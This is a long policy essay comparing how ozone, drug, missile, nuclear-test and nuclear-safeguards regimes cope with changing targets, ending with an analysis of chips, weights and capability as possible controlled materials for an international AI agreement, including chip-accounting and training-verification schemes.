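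Screening also depends on recognising what is dangerous, so it can go out of date, as a chemical schedule can. In October 2025, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues in a Microsoft-led team published a test of this in *Science*. They used AI tools to design, but not make, altered versions of known harmful proteins. The software predicted that these versions might still work despite their different sequences. Some screening programs missed many of them.

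The researchers warned the software's developers before publishing and worked with them on a fix. The updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions judged most likely to work. A few companies could make this change themselves, whereas adding Novichoks to the chemical schedules took 600 days of diplomacy. The remaining 3 per cent is harder to interpret, because nobody has made those proteins to see whether they are harmful. The team kept the most sensitive data out of the paper, and IBBIS screens the researchers who ask to see it.

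## Ozone, drug, missile and nuclear-test rules

Like DNA screening and the chemical schedules, international rules on ozone and drugs rely on lists of substances, and governments have had to add to them as manufacturers switched to new ones. The main rule on missile exports instead sets a performance threshold, which is the same as in 1987 but no longer separates dangerous machines from ordinary ones very well. Nuclear-test bans rely on detecting the physical effects of an explosion, which don't change, so engineers have only had to improve the detectors.

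### Ozone: changing substances and a second measure

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits gases that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Its first lists covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), common in refrigerators and spray cans, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Each has an *ozone-depleting potential*, the damage it does compared with the same weight of CFC-11. According to UNEP's *Article 3*, the treaty text on the UN Environment Programme's site, a country multiplies its annual production of each substance by this number and adds up the results for each group:

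Calculated level = sum of (tonnes produced × ozone-depleting potential)

Consumption is production plus imports minus exports, with the same weights. Take an invented country that makes 100 tonnes of halon-1211, which has a potential of 3, and 20 tonnes of halon-1301, which has a potential of 10:

(100 × 3) + (20 × 10) = 500

If it stopped making halon-1301, it could make about 67 more tonnes of halon-1211 and still be at 500. The limit applies to the total damage, so companies can give up whichever substances are easiest to replace.

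Governments can change the weights, limits and deadlines for listed substances by *adjustment*. They try to reach consensus, but under the 1987 wording published by UNEP, a two-thirds majority could decide as a last resort if it represented at least half of total consumption. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after official notice. In December 1995, for example, the parties cut the weight of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6 (International Environmental Agreements Database Project, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). Adjustments also made the treaty much stricter. The 1987 text only required countries to halve their CFC use, but by 1992 the parties had agreed that rich countries would stop making CFCs by 1996.

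Adding a new kind of substance takes an *amendment*, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A meeting in Montreal in September 1997 adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments took effect for everyone six months after the notice of 5 December, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database Project. The amendment needed 20 ratifications and didn't enter into force until November 1999.

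Amendments were needed because companies kept switching to new substances. They first replaced many CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which do less damage to ozone, and a 1992 amendment limited those too. They then moved to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone, so any quantity would have counted as zero in the original formula. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Annexes* (1987), in their current form, give HFC-134 a *global warming potential* of 1,100, meaning a tonne of it warms the climate over a century as much as 1,100 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

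To control HFCs, the parties had to change how the Protocol measures substances as well as which ones it lists. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed this in 2009, but India and several other countries resisted for years. The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019. It puts HFCs in a new annex and weights them by warming instead of ozone damage. Most rich countries must cut their HFC use by 85 per cent by 2036, and most developing countries by 80 per cent by 2045. The amendment otherwise reuses the Protocol's existing mechanisms. Its first article, in the UK government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), adds the new annex to the definition of a controlled substance.

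Countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the listed ozone-depleting substances, and the UN (2018) expected the ozone layer to recover by about mid-century. It helped that a few companies made most of the CFCs and could sell the replacements.

Scientists can also detect undeclared production by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were declaring almost no production. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

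### Drugs: one new compound after another

Refrigerator companies usually replace CFCs to comply with the law, while makers of illegal drugs often change substances to get around it.

Three UN conventions list drugs and their ingredients. The 1961 convention covers drugs such as opium, cocaine and cannabis, and the 1971 convention covers others such as amphetamines and LSD. Each sorts its drugs into four schedules with different levels of control. The 1988 convention adds two tables of *precursors*, the chemicals used to make drugs. For legal medicines such as morphine, the system includes a form of material accountancy. Governments send the International Narcotics Control Board estimates of medical need and figures for production, trade and stocks, and the Board looks for discrepancies.

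Updating these lists is fairly quick for international law. World Health Organization experts assess drugs and the Board assesses precursors, then the 53 countries on the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs vote. No country has to ratify the change. An addition under the 1961 convention applies as soon as a government receives notice of it, and additions under the other two apply after 180 days.

Even so, new drugs appear much faster than the Commission lists them. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) uses the term *new psychoactive substances* for drugs of abuse that were outside the 1961 and 1971 schedules when they emerged. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) counts a record 755 of them on the market in 2024, including 118 that nobody had reported before. The Commission has typically added fewer than a dozen drugs a year.

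That comparison overstates the problem, because many new substances turn up in a few seizures and then disappear, so listing them internationally would achieve little. The count also depends on how many laboratories are looking and when they report. In October 2025, with data still coming in, UNODC's *Record high of 688 individual NPS reported worldwide in 2024* (2025) gave a figure 67 lower for the same year. First-time reports don't rise every year, and they were at their lowest in a decade in 2022, according to UNODC's *101 newly emerged NPS reported in 2024* (2025). But the cumulative total had passed 1,500 by August 2026, according to UNODC (2026), which is far more than the Commission can review one at a time.

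Producers also change ingredients. When governments control a precursor, suppliers can offer a closely related chemical that isn't in the tables. In March 2024 the Commission responded by adding 18 precursors at once, 16 of them from groups of closely related chemicals, to cover both likely substitutes and those already in use.

Some governments have gone further and banned whole families of drugs. China banned fentanyl-related substances as a family in 2019. The United States had done so temporarily in 2018 and made its ban permanent in 2025. After China's ban, direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States fell sharply, but Mexican criminal groups made the drug from imported Chinese ingredients. The nitazenes, another family of synthetic opioids, also spread, and China banned that whole family in 2025. Broad bans can also hinder research, because scientists need special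 permission to study members of a banned family that may be harmless or medically useful.

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 bans the supply of any substance that affects the mind, rather than only those on a list. It exempts things like alcohol, caffeine and medicines. This works much like the general purpose criterion in the weapons treaties, but prosecutors may have to prove what a new compound does to the brain.

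Illegal drug use has grown despite these controls. About 331 million people used drugs in 2024, or 6.2 per cent of those aged 15 to 64, compared with 5.2 per cent a decade earlier, UN News (2026) reports. IDPC's *Documenting failure, avoiding solutions* (2026), from a network of groups critical of current drug policy, points to illegal markets that keep adapting to law enforcement. That partly explains the growth, but 256 million of those people used cannabis, which has been on the lists since 1961. The list is up to date for cannabis, but the plant is easy to grow, so it fails the test of difficulty of production.

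### Missiles: a fixed figure and new aircraft

The Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987, is a voluntary arrangement that now has 35 member countries. It has no inspectors, and members apply its guidelines through their own export licences. Its strictest controls are for Category I, which covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to apply a "strong presumption of denial" to these exports, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*.

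The founders of the Missile Technology Control Regime were worried about nuclear weapons. They took 500 kilograms as roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead and 300 kilometres as about the shortest range that would matter in a regional war. Both limits are easy to define, but a missile can often fly further with a lighter load, so officials have to consider what a system could do as well as what its maker advertises.

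Manufacturers design missiles to stay just under the limit, as reactor companies do when they choose fuel at 19.75 per cent enrichment. Russia advertises a range of 280 kilometres for the export version of its Iskander missile. The BrahMos cruise missile, which Russia and India developed together, had an official range of 290 kilometres until India joined the regime in 2016.

Drones fit the rule badly. The 1987 definition included target and reconnaissance drones, so large modern ones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper fall into Category I. An F-16 fighter can carry more and fly much faster, but it is exempt because the regime excludes manned aircraft. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, a defence of the American policy, says that many drones meet the definition without posing the nuclear threat it was meant to address, and calls the regime "gravely out of date" for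 them.

The figure also misses weapons that now do great damage. Russia has attacked Ukraine with thousands of drones based on Iran's Shahed-136, which carries a roughly 50-kilogram warhead well over 1,000 kilometres. That is about a tenth of the Category I payload, so the design belongs in Category II, where members have more discretion. Cheap, accurate drones can do serious harm with conventional explosives when an army launches hundreds in a night, but a 50-kilogram payload seemed a minor concern when the fear was a nuclear warhead.

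Changing the regime's rules requires consensus. The United States proposed looser treatment for slower drones in March 2018 but did not win agreement. On 24 July 2020, it announced that it would act alone and treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. The Biden administration kept the policy. Shortly before leaving office in 2025, it also allowed more flexible review of some Category I missiles, drones and space rockets for partners with strong export controls, as CSIS's *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* describes.

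The United States went further on 15 September 2025, when the State Department said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* cites a Reuters report that this would allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* considers this a modest step and calls for more radical reform, arguing that selling American missiles and drones to chosen partners should count as part of the solution to today's threats.

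There was a good case for updating the rule, especially since China, which is outside the regime, was already selling armed drones to some of the same customers. But a member that reinterprets the rule for its own exports makes it harder to object when another member does the same. In five years the United States added a speed-based exception to the 300-kilometre, 500-kilogram limit and then moved to case-by-case review, while the regime's official figures did not change.

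### Nuclear tests: better detectors for the same explosion

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but underground tests remained legal. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. Every nuclear explosion releases a great deal of energy and radioactive material in a fraction of a second. Monitoring detects these physical signs, as the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) explains, so it doesn't require knowing the weapon's design.

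The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a network that will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories when complete. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations pick up very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles, and some also collect gases. By the end of 2025, 293 stations had been certified, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), up from three in October 2000.

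Analysts estimate the size of an underground explosion from its seismic magnitude, m. For past tests above about a kiloton, the National Research Council gives this relation, where Y is the explosive yield in kilotons of TNT:

m = A + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

The constant A depends on the rock. It is about 4.45 at Lop Nor, China's test site, and 4.05 in Nevada, where the ground weakens the waves more. A magnitude of 4.45 would therefore mean a 1-kiloton explosion at Lop Nor but one of about 3.4 kilotons in Nevada. The measured effect is stable, but analysts need to know the local geology to interpret it.

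Analysts also have to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and produces strong compression waves, while an earthquake produces relatively more sideways shaking. About 21 seismic events above magnitude 4 occur on an average day, and the number grows roughly tenfold with each one-unit drop in magnitude. More sensitive detectors therefore give analysts many more events to rule out.

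Engineers and seismologists have so far kept getting better at detecting small nuclear tests. In 2002 American experts expected the finished monitoring network to detect and identify tests of at least a kiloton with high confidence, if nobody tried to hide them. By 2012 the National Research Council put the detection threshold at about 200 tons for global monitoring and about 20 tons for regional monitoring of countries of concern to the United States. Much of the gain came from more stations, greater computing power and better use of waves recorded within 1,600 kilometres of an event.

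The monitoring network improved between North Korea's first nuclear test and its sixth. More than 20 seismic stations registered the first, in October 2006, when the network was only 60 per cent operational. Two weeks later a station in Yellowknife, Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, detected traces of radioactive xenon, which confirmed that the explosion was nuclear. More than 100 facilities registered the sixth test, in September 2017, according to the CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*.

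Baker counts this network among the systems with no known major failures, but North Korea announced its tests and made no lasting attempt to hide them. A government that wanted secrecy would choose a much smaller explosion or try to muffle the blast.

Very small tests are the network's main weakness. In October 2025 Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (CTBTO (2025)). Rudaw reports that by April 2026 he had told reporters that confidence was much lower for explosions below 500 tonnes of TNT. That is about 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

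A dispute over China explains the more careful wording. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. Floyd first said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test. Eleven days later, in a fuller statement, he said that it had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, far below the 500-tonne level, and that their cause could not be determined from this data alone (CTBTO (2026)). The data therefore cannot establish whether China carried out a test.

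The treaty would let inspectors search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres in such cases, but it is not yet in force. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th country to ratify it, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing treaty universalisation* (2026). However, the treaty can take effect only when all 44 countries on a special list have ratified it, and nine have not: the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, Egypt and North Korea. Russia had ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

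The monitoring network operates anyway, on a provisional basis. Its problems are mostly practical, such as equipment past its useful life and a budget for 2026 and 2027 with no increase even for inflation. The political restraint on testing is less secure. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). No country has declared a test since North Korea did in 2017, and in January 2026 that gap became the longest since 1945.

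A test ban also controls only one stage of weapons work. Experienced nuclear powers can rely on simulation instead of tests, and a simple bomb may not need a full test. The United States dropped such a bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design, and South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without exploding any.

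## Whether a stable target made these regimes last

The ozone, drug, missile and test-ban rules have all been in use for decades, although only some of them have a stable target. This casts some doubt on the first premise of the argument about AI, that regimes such as nuclear safeguards lasted because their target changes slowly. The drug conventions have also lasted in the sense that they are still in force, but illegal supply persists.

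### Delays between a surprise and a rule

If a stable target protects a regime from the pacing problem, it might show in how quickly governments respond when something catches them out.

| Start of the clock | Rule | In force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's nuclear test, May 1974 | Export guidelines of the main nuclear suppliers | 1978 | About 4 years |
| Iraq admits secret enrichment, July 1991 | Earlier reporting of new plants' designs | 1992 | Under 18 months |
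| Iraq admits secret enrichment, July 1991 | Additional Protocol | In four states by December 1998 | At most 7 years 5 months |
| Salisbury attack, March 2018 | Novichoks added to Schedule 1 | June 2020 | 2 years 3 months |
| First proposal to limit HFCs under the Montreal Protocol, 2009 | Kigali Amendment | January 2019 | 9 to 10 years |
| American proposal on slower drones, March 2018 | Change to the missile regime | Not agreed | Over 8 years so far |
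| Russia admits the Soviet biological programme, 1992 | Verification of the Biological Weapons Convention | Not agreed | About 34 years so far |

Each delay is counted from the event that made the problem public, if there was a single one. HFCs and drones had no such event, so their rows start with a formal proposal. The choice of starting point can change the delay greatly. If the Novichok count started when a Russian chemist revealed the programme in the early 1990s, the delay would be over 25 years instead of about two.

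"In force" also means different things. The suppliers' guidelines are voluntary, and according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, suppliers didn't agree until April 1992 that buyers must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The count of four Additional Protocols comes from Carlson, Bragin and colleagues (1999), officials at Australia's safeguards office, who saw no reason why most states couldn't have one by 2000, but only 84 states had one by September 2007.

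The delays are no shorter where the target is stable, and depend more on whether each state had to ratify the change. After the discovery in Iraq, the IAEA's Board changed the reporting rule within 18 months, while the Additional Protocol, which each state had to accept separately, took years. The drone proposal is an exception because it failed even though it needed no ratification.

However, the table records only surprises, so it can't show how often a rule coped with new technology. No row concerns the definition of plutonium. The nuclear changes in the table concern who may buy equipment and what inspectors may see, while the changes for Novichoks and HFCs added substances to a list. This supports the premise somewhat, but it comes from only a few cases.

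Findlay's 2007 article *Looking Back* compares the history of safeguards to punctuated equilibrium in biology, in which long periods of little change end in sudden shocks. He expected that only another crisis would make the Additional Protocol compulsory. The collapse of inspections in Iran since June 2025 is surely a crisis, but the Protocol is still voluntary.

### The political bargain

The NPT offered civil nuclear technology to states without nuclear weapons, along with a promise of disarmament by the five states that had them. Argentina, which stayed out until 1995, called this "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

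Many governments joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty for reasons unrelated to how easy plutonium is to measure. Indonesia showed little interest for most of the 1970s, then joined when it wanted power reactors. South Korea ratified in 1975 after the United States threatened to cancel economic and nuclear contracts. Japan ratified in 1976 after the United States reaffirmed that it would defend the country.

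Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) combine these motives in a formal theory. In their theory, the superpowers had to work together to coerce reluctant states, and could do so only because most other states complied voluntarily in return for the treaty's benefits. Coe and Vaynman found support for this in data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules.

But the treaty outlasted the Cold War. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that China, France, Argentina and Brazil joined after the Cold War ended, and that the parties made the treaty permanent in 1995. Some parties are also dissatisfied with how others have kept their side of the bargain. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, finds continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation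 and peaceful uses. Yet only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

The bargain may still decide whether the regime lasts in the long run. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (January 2026) argues that competition between the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation that supported the regime. For example, Russia is building power reactors for Egypt, although Egypt has no Additional Protocol. If the regime weakens over the next decade while plutonium's physical properties stay the same, that will be strong evidence for the political explanation.

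But a stable target can also help make a bargain possible. Exporters could offer reactors in exchange for a promise of peaceful use partly because inspectors could check where the uranium and plutonium went, which made the offer much less risky for them.

### Revising methods without reopening the treaty

Carlson and colleagues call safeguards "an evolutionary, not a static, system". They agree that the older methods relied on nuclear material being fairly easy to measure, but say the system was moving from measuring declared stocks towards assessing a country as a whole, with new tools such as remote cameras and environmental sampling. On this view, safeguards lasted because the IAEA could change its methods under the same treaty.

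Scholars of treaty design study this as one kind of *flexibility*. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares flexible provisions to insurance, because governments are more willing to make a demanding promise if they can later adjust it, suspend it or leave. If adjustment is too easy, governments will avoid their obligations whenever compliance is inconvenient, but if it is too hard, they may refuse to sign, or break the rules when compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome. Of the mechanisms Helfer lists, amendment procedures and powers given to international organisations are the most relevant to pacing.

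The NPT's best-known flexible provision, its initial term of 25 years, had a different purpose. The first American and Soviet drafts had no time limit. According to Michal Onderco's book *Networked Nonproliferation*, America's European allies insisted on the 25-year term because they worried about the treaty's effects on their security and economies.

Barbara Koremenos uses the NPT as a case study in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). In her model, governments don't know at first how an agreement will divide the gains between them, so they sign for a limited time and renegotiate once they have some experience. Renegotiation is less useful when outside events also affect the results, because governments then can't tell which results the agreement caused. Her later article *Contracting around International Uncertainty* tested a related theory on a random sample of agreements and found that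 limited terms were more common where uncertainty was greater.

This research explains how a treaty can survive doubts about who will benefit, but it is less informative about whether inspectors can keep up with new machines. The record on that is mixed. INFCIRC/153 already let the IAEA consider a country's circumstances when planning inspections, but Carlson and colleagues report that the agency instead allocated them largely by the amount of declared material. As a result, Germany, Japan and Canada at one point took up some 70 per cent of all inspection time, which their large and complex nuclear industries only partly justified. Iraq, with little declared material, got about two visits a year to its main site. The stable target made safeguards worse in this respect, because inspectors concentrated on the places with the most material to count.

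A later attempt at reform also stalled. Findlay describes a committee on strengthening safeguards that closed in 2007 after two unproductive years. The IAEA's staff had proposed at least 18 improvements, but the members couldn't agree on a work plan. Any IAEA member could take part, including Iran, which obstructed the work.

Drug control is a stronger counterexample. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs can revise its rules more easily than most treaty bodies, yet new drugs still appear much faster than it lists them.

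### Bans that need no list

A broad ban can last because it contains nothing to update. The Chemical Weapons Convention banned the attacks with Novichok and chlorine, although neither chemical was on the convention's schedules at the time.

This is good evidence that a ban's wording can still apply after technology changes, but much weaker evidence that governments obey the ban. The Soviet Union helped launch the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, and Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

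A ban on a purpose can also have gaps if governments don't anticipate that a state might call a bomb something else. India described its 1974 test as a peaceful nuclear explosion. The test did not break a safeguards agreement, but, as Findlay explains, it drew attention to a loophole in agreements that prohibited only "weapons purposes". The NPT, which India never joined, forbids members without nuclear weapons from having any nuclear explosive device.

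### Low demand for the weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, although dozens have the money and skill to build them. One explanation is that most governments never wanted nuclear weapons, because the weapons might be expensive and provoke neighbours, and many states already had a nuclear-armed ally. Sceptics quoted by CSIS conclude that the NPT mainly "screens" its members, meaning that states join because they have already decided against the bomb.

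Some states joined the NPT and then took little interest in it. Findlay reports that 30 members, most of them African states, had still not brought the required safeguards agreement into force as of September 2007. Their membership made the treaty look more universal but probably prevented very few bombs.

Low demand for nuclear weapons can't fully explain the NPT's record, because Iraq, Libya and North Korea all pursued them while they were members. Researchers have therefore tried to separate the treaty's effect from the intentions of the states that join it. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 statistical studies, of which six linked the NPT to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

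Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt to measure the treaty's effect in a 2016 study. They compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join, and estimated the chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year at 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members. But governments that want a bomb try to hide it, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Even if the treaty caused the whole difference, the estimates don't separate the effect of counting plutonium from that of American pressure or the promise of reactors.

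### Biological weapons and drugs as tests

The Biological Weapons Convention has no countable material to track, no inspectors and no agreed way to verify compliance. Yet biological weapons have not become widespread, which CBW Events calls an "underlying success" and credits in large part to the treaty. If that is right, a regime can last and do some good without a stable target.

It is hard to tell how much the Biological Weapons Convention has done to keep biological weapons rare, because officials doubted their military value even before the treaty. The weapons may be rare mainly because few governments want them. It is also hard to be sure that they are rare, because the very large Soviet programme went unproven for a long time and a smaller one could remain hidden today.

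Drug control has a measurable target, since laboratories can identify and weigh drugs, but hundreds of millions of people want them. Cannabis is a better test of the effect of a stable target than new synthetic drugs, which keep changing. The 1961 drug convention already covered cannabis, yet it is still the most widely used of the listed drugs. A rule can therefore be ineffective even when its target is stable and measurable, particularly if anyone can grow it at home.

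Nuclear material is much harder to produce than cannabis and has far fewer buyers, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference matters more. To find out, we would need something that many people want, that is hard to make and easy to measure. CFCs come fairly close, since only a few companies made most of them, but those companies could also sell the replacements.

### What so few cases can establish

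No statistical method can use these seven regimes to separate the effects of the five possible explanations, counting the stable target. If each explanation is either present or absent, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, and seven regimes can cover at most seven of them. The regimes also influenced each other, and people tend to study the ones that survived.

A few cases can still rule out very strong claims. The biological weapons treaty has lasted without a stable target, so a treaty doesn't need one to last. Having a stable target also isn't enough to control the harm, since cannabis is one and is still widely available.

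Comparisons within one country are more informative about whether a stable target helps. For years, Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while letting inspectors check its reactor fuel. It left that fuel alone until its crash effort of 1990. The treaty's political bargain and ban, and Iraq's desire for a bomb, applied equally to both materials, but inspectors were counting only the fuel. Carlson and colleagues explain that a state that expects inspectors to detect diversion has an incentive to build secret plants instead. Those plants are slow and expensive, so counting the declared material delays a bomb and makes it more expensive, even when it doesn't prevent the attempt.

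A stable target therefore seems helpful, but neither necessary nor sufficient, for a regime to last. It makes rules less likely to go out of date and gives inspectors something to check before a weapon exists. Politics and demand probably matter more to whether governments join a treaty and stay in it. The first premise is too strong if it means that nuclear safeguards lasted only because of the material, but it is reasonable to say that the material made them easier to maintain.

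## What could serve as the controlled material of AI

If AI has a stable target, an agreement could control it much as the NPT controls uranium and plutonium. Writers on AI governance have suggested at least seven candidates, which vary widely in how well they do on the six tests.

| Candidate | Necessary | Hard to make | Measurable | Fixed amount | Separable | Conserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
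| Advanced AI chips | For large-scale training | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Chip-making equipment | Only for new chips | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Data centres and their power | For large-scale training | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Training data | Yes, but no particular set | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Model weights | Yes | Only the first copy | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
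| Skilled researchers | For now | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Measured capability | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, if the test is good | Partly | Does not apply |

Model weights and measured capability are closest to the harm. An inspector could test what a finished model can do regardless of the chips and methods used to build it, so a limit on capability would still apply if the hardware changed. But inspectors can only run this test after someone has built the model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain dangerous abilities. By the time inspectors find such an ability, the weights are already a file that someone can copy.

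Training data is just as easy to copy, and much of it is on the public web. Some kinds might still be worth controlling. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, had a stricter reporting rule for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Researchers can't be copied, but they can teach others, and counting them doesn't show what they are working on.

The remaining candidates are physical. Buildings and power lines show where large-scale computing happens, but not what is being computed. Controls on chip-making equipment would not stop existing chips from running. Most proposals would control the chips themselves, because chips do the computing and an inspector can number each one and track it from the factory. Chips still fail two tests, because a chip that trains a dangerous model looks the same as one that forecasts the weather, and the number of chips a dangerous model requires falls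 as methods improve.

### Four properties of computing hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry and colleagues, makes the standard case for chips by naming four properties that other inputs to AI lack. Computing hardware is *detectable*, since large clusters are hard to hide. It is *excludable*, meaning that suppliers can in practice keep some parties from getting it. It is *quantifiable*, because engineers can state a chip's speed, memory and communication bandwidth fairly objectively. Its *supply is concentrated* in a few companies. Sastry and colleagues say this suggests an analogy with uranium.

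The first and third properties make up the measurability test, and the other two are mostly about difficulty of production. The list omits the two tests that chips fail, which are separability and a fixed relation between amount and harm. So someone could accept that chips have all four properties and still doubt that they are a stable target.

Some of these properties have held up better than others since 2024. Large sites still look detectable, since analysts can follow them through satellite images and planning documents. According to the draft agreement, large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist as of November 2025, though governments might start to build them.

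The hardware can be quantified, but its use cannot. Regulators who set training compute thresholds have to take the developer's word for the figure because they have no technical way to check it. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) describe this gap in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* and write that any international agreement would also face it, at higher stakes.

Supply is still concentrated. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips. But China is building its own chip industry. Plutonium is hard to make for physical reasons, whereas chip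 supply is concentrated because of how the industry developed, and that could change within the lifetime of a treaty. Excludability is the most disputed of the four, because of smuggling and Chinese-made chips.

### Accounting for chips

In a 2023 appendix, Baker described how an international organisation could keep accounts of AI chips, mostly with methods that nuclear inspectors already use. It would work like this:

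1. *Registration at the factory.* Every chip gets a unique identifier, and governments declare the machines that make chips as well as the chips themselves. Instruments on those machines record how much they produce. Inspectors check the factory's layout for hidden rooms, and monitors at the exits look for undeclared shipments.
2. *Declared locations.* Owners may keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and places that destroy old chips, or in transit for a limited time. Each government keeps the organisation informed of where its chips are.
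3. *Sample inspections.* Inspectors choose identifiers at random from the declared list. The operator has to produce those chips, and the inspectors check that nobody has tampered with them. They also count the chips in server rooms and watch the exits, in case someone moves undeclared chips out ahead of them.
4. *A search for undeclared sites.* Governments use satellites, track purchases of data-centre equipment and interview staff. If they suspect a particular place, they can demand a challenge inspection.

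An operator who had secretly sold some chips might claim to have shipped them yesterday. To counter this, Baker proposes requiring each site to hold a chip for a minimum time before sending it on.

Chips suit sampling better than fuel assemblies do, because a large training run needs so many of them. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips and has secretly moved 1,000 elsewhere. The number of chips that inspectors must ask for, to have a 90 per cent chance of naming at least one missing chip, is:

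ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 230

In the cooling pool described earlier, inspectors looking for two dummies had to test 410 of 600 assemblies to reach the same odds.

Baker also estimated that the direct costs of inspecting data centres would be lower than the IAEA's inspection costs or at most ten times higher. The estimate assumed somewhere between 100 and 1,000 large data centres, fewer of them with advanced AI chips, compared with about 2,900 IAEA field inspections a year. The cost range is wide, and one of Baker's sources claimed that the number of large data centres had doubled in five years.

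Baker counts at least five layers of defence against hiding a large number of chips at a secret site, and three against tampering with declared chips. Baker tentatively calls such a system highly reliable, but describes it only to show that it could be done and says it is "not a policy suggestion". The layers are not fully independent, because several rely on national intelligence agencies, as does the IAEA's search for secret nuclear sites.

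### Checking what the chips computed

Even perfect chip accounts would only show where the chips are. Shavit proposed a way to check what the chips had been used for, and Baker's accounts are meant to support that check.

During training, a model's weights are split across the chips' memory. In Shavit's scheme, built-in software would pause each chip at random moments and copy the weights it held. The chip would keep only a *hash* of the copy, a short code that is practically impossible to match with any other data. The developer would store the copy, along with a *training transcript* that records the data, the settings and a series of earlier versions of the weights.

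Inspectors would then pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask for the matching transcripts. To test a transcript, they would rerun short stretches of training and check whether the resulting weights roughly matched the record. They would do this on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the inspectors would never see the developer's data. The special accounting zones that INFCIRC/153 allows around secret factory processes are a similar compromise.

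Shavit estimated how many inspectors the world would need to catch a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. The estimate assumes 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Such a chip could do about 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations a day. It would also take a snapshot about once every ten days, so there is a 95 per cent chance that it took at least one in a month. If the run lasted 30 days:

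Chips used = 9.9 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.6 × 10²⁰ × 30) ≈ 1,270

Chance that a random chip holds evidence = (1,270 ÷ 10,000,000) × 95% ≈ 0.012%

Samples for a 90% chance of finding one = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.00012) ≈ 19,000 a month

That is about 232,000 chips to sample each year. If one inspector can check 1,000 a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The IAEA had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

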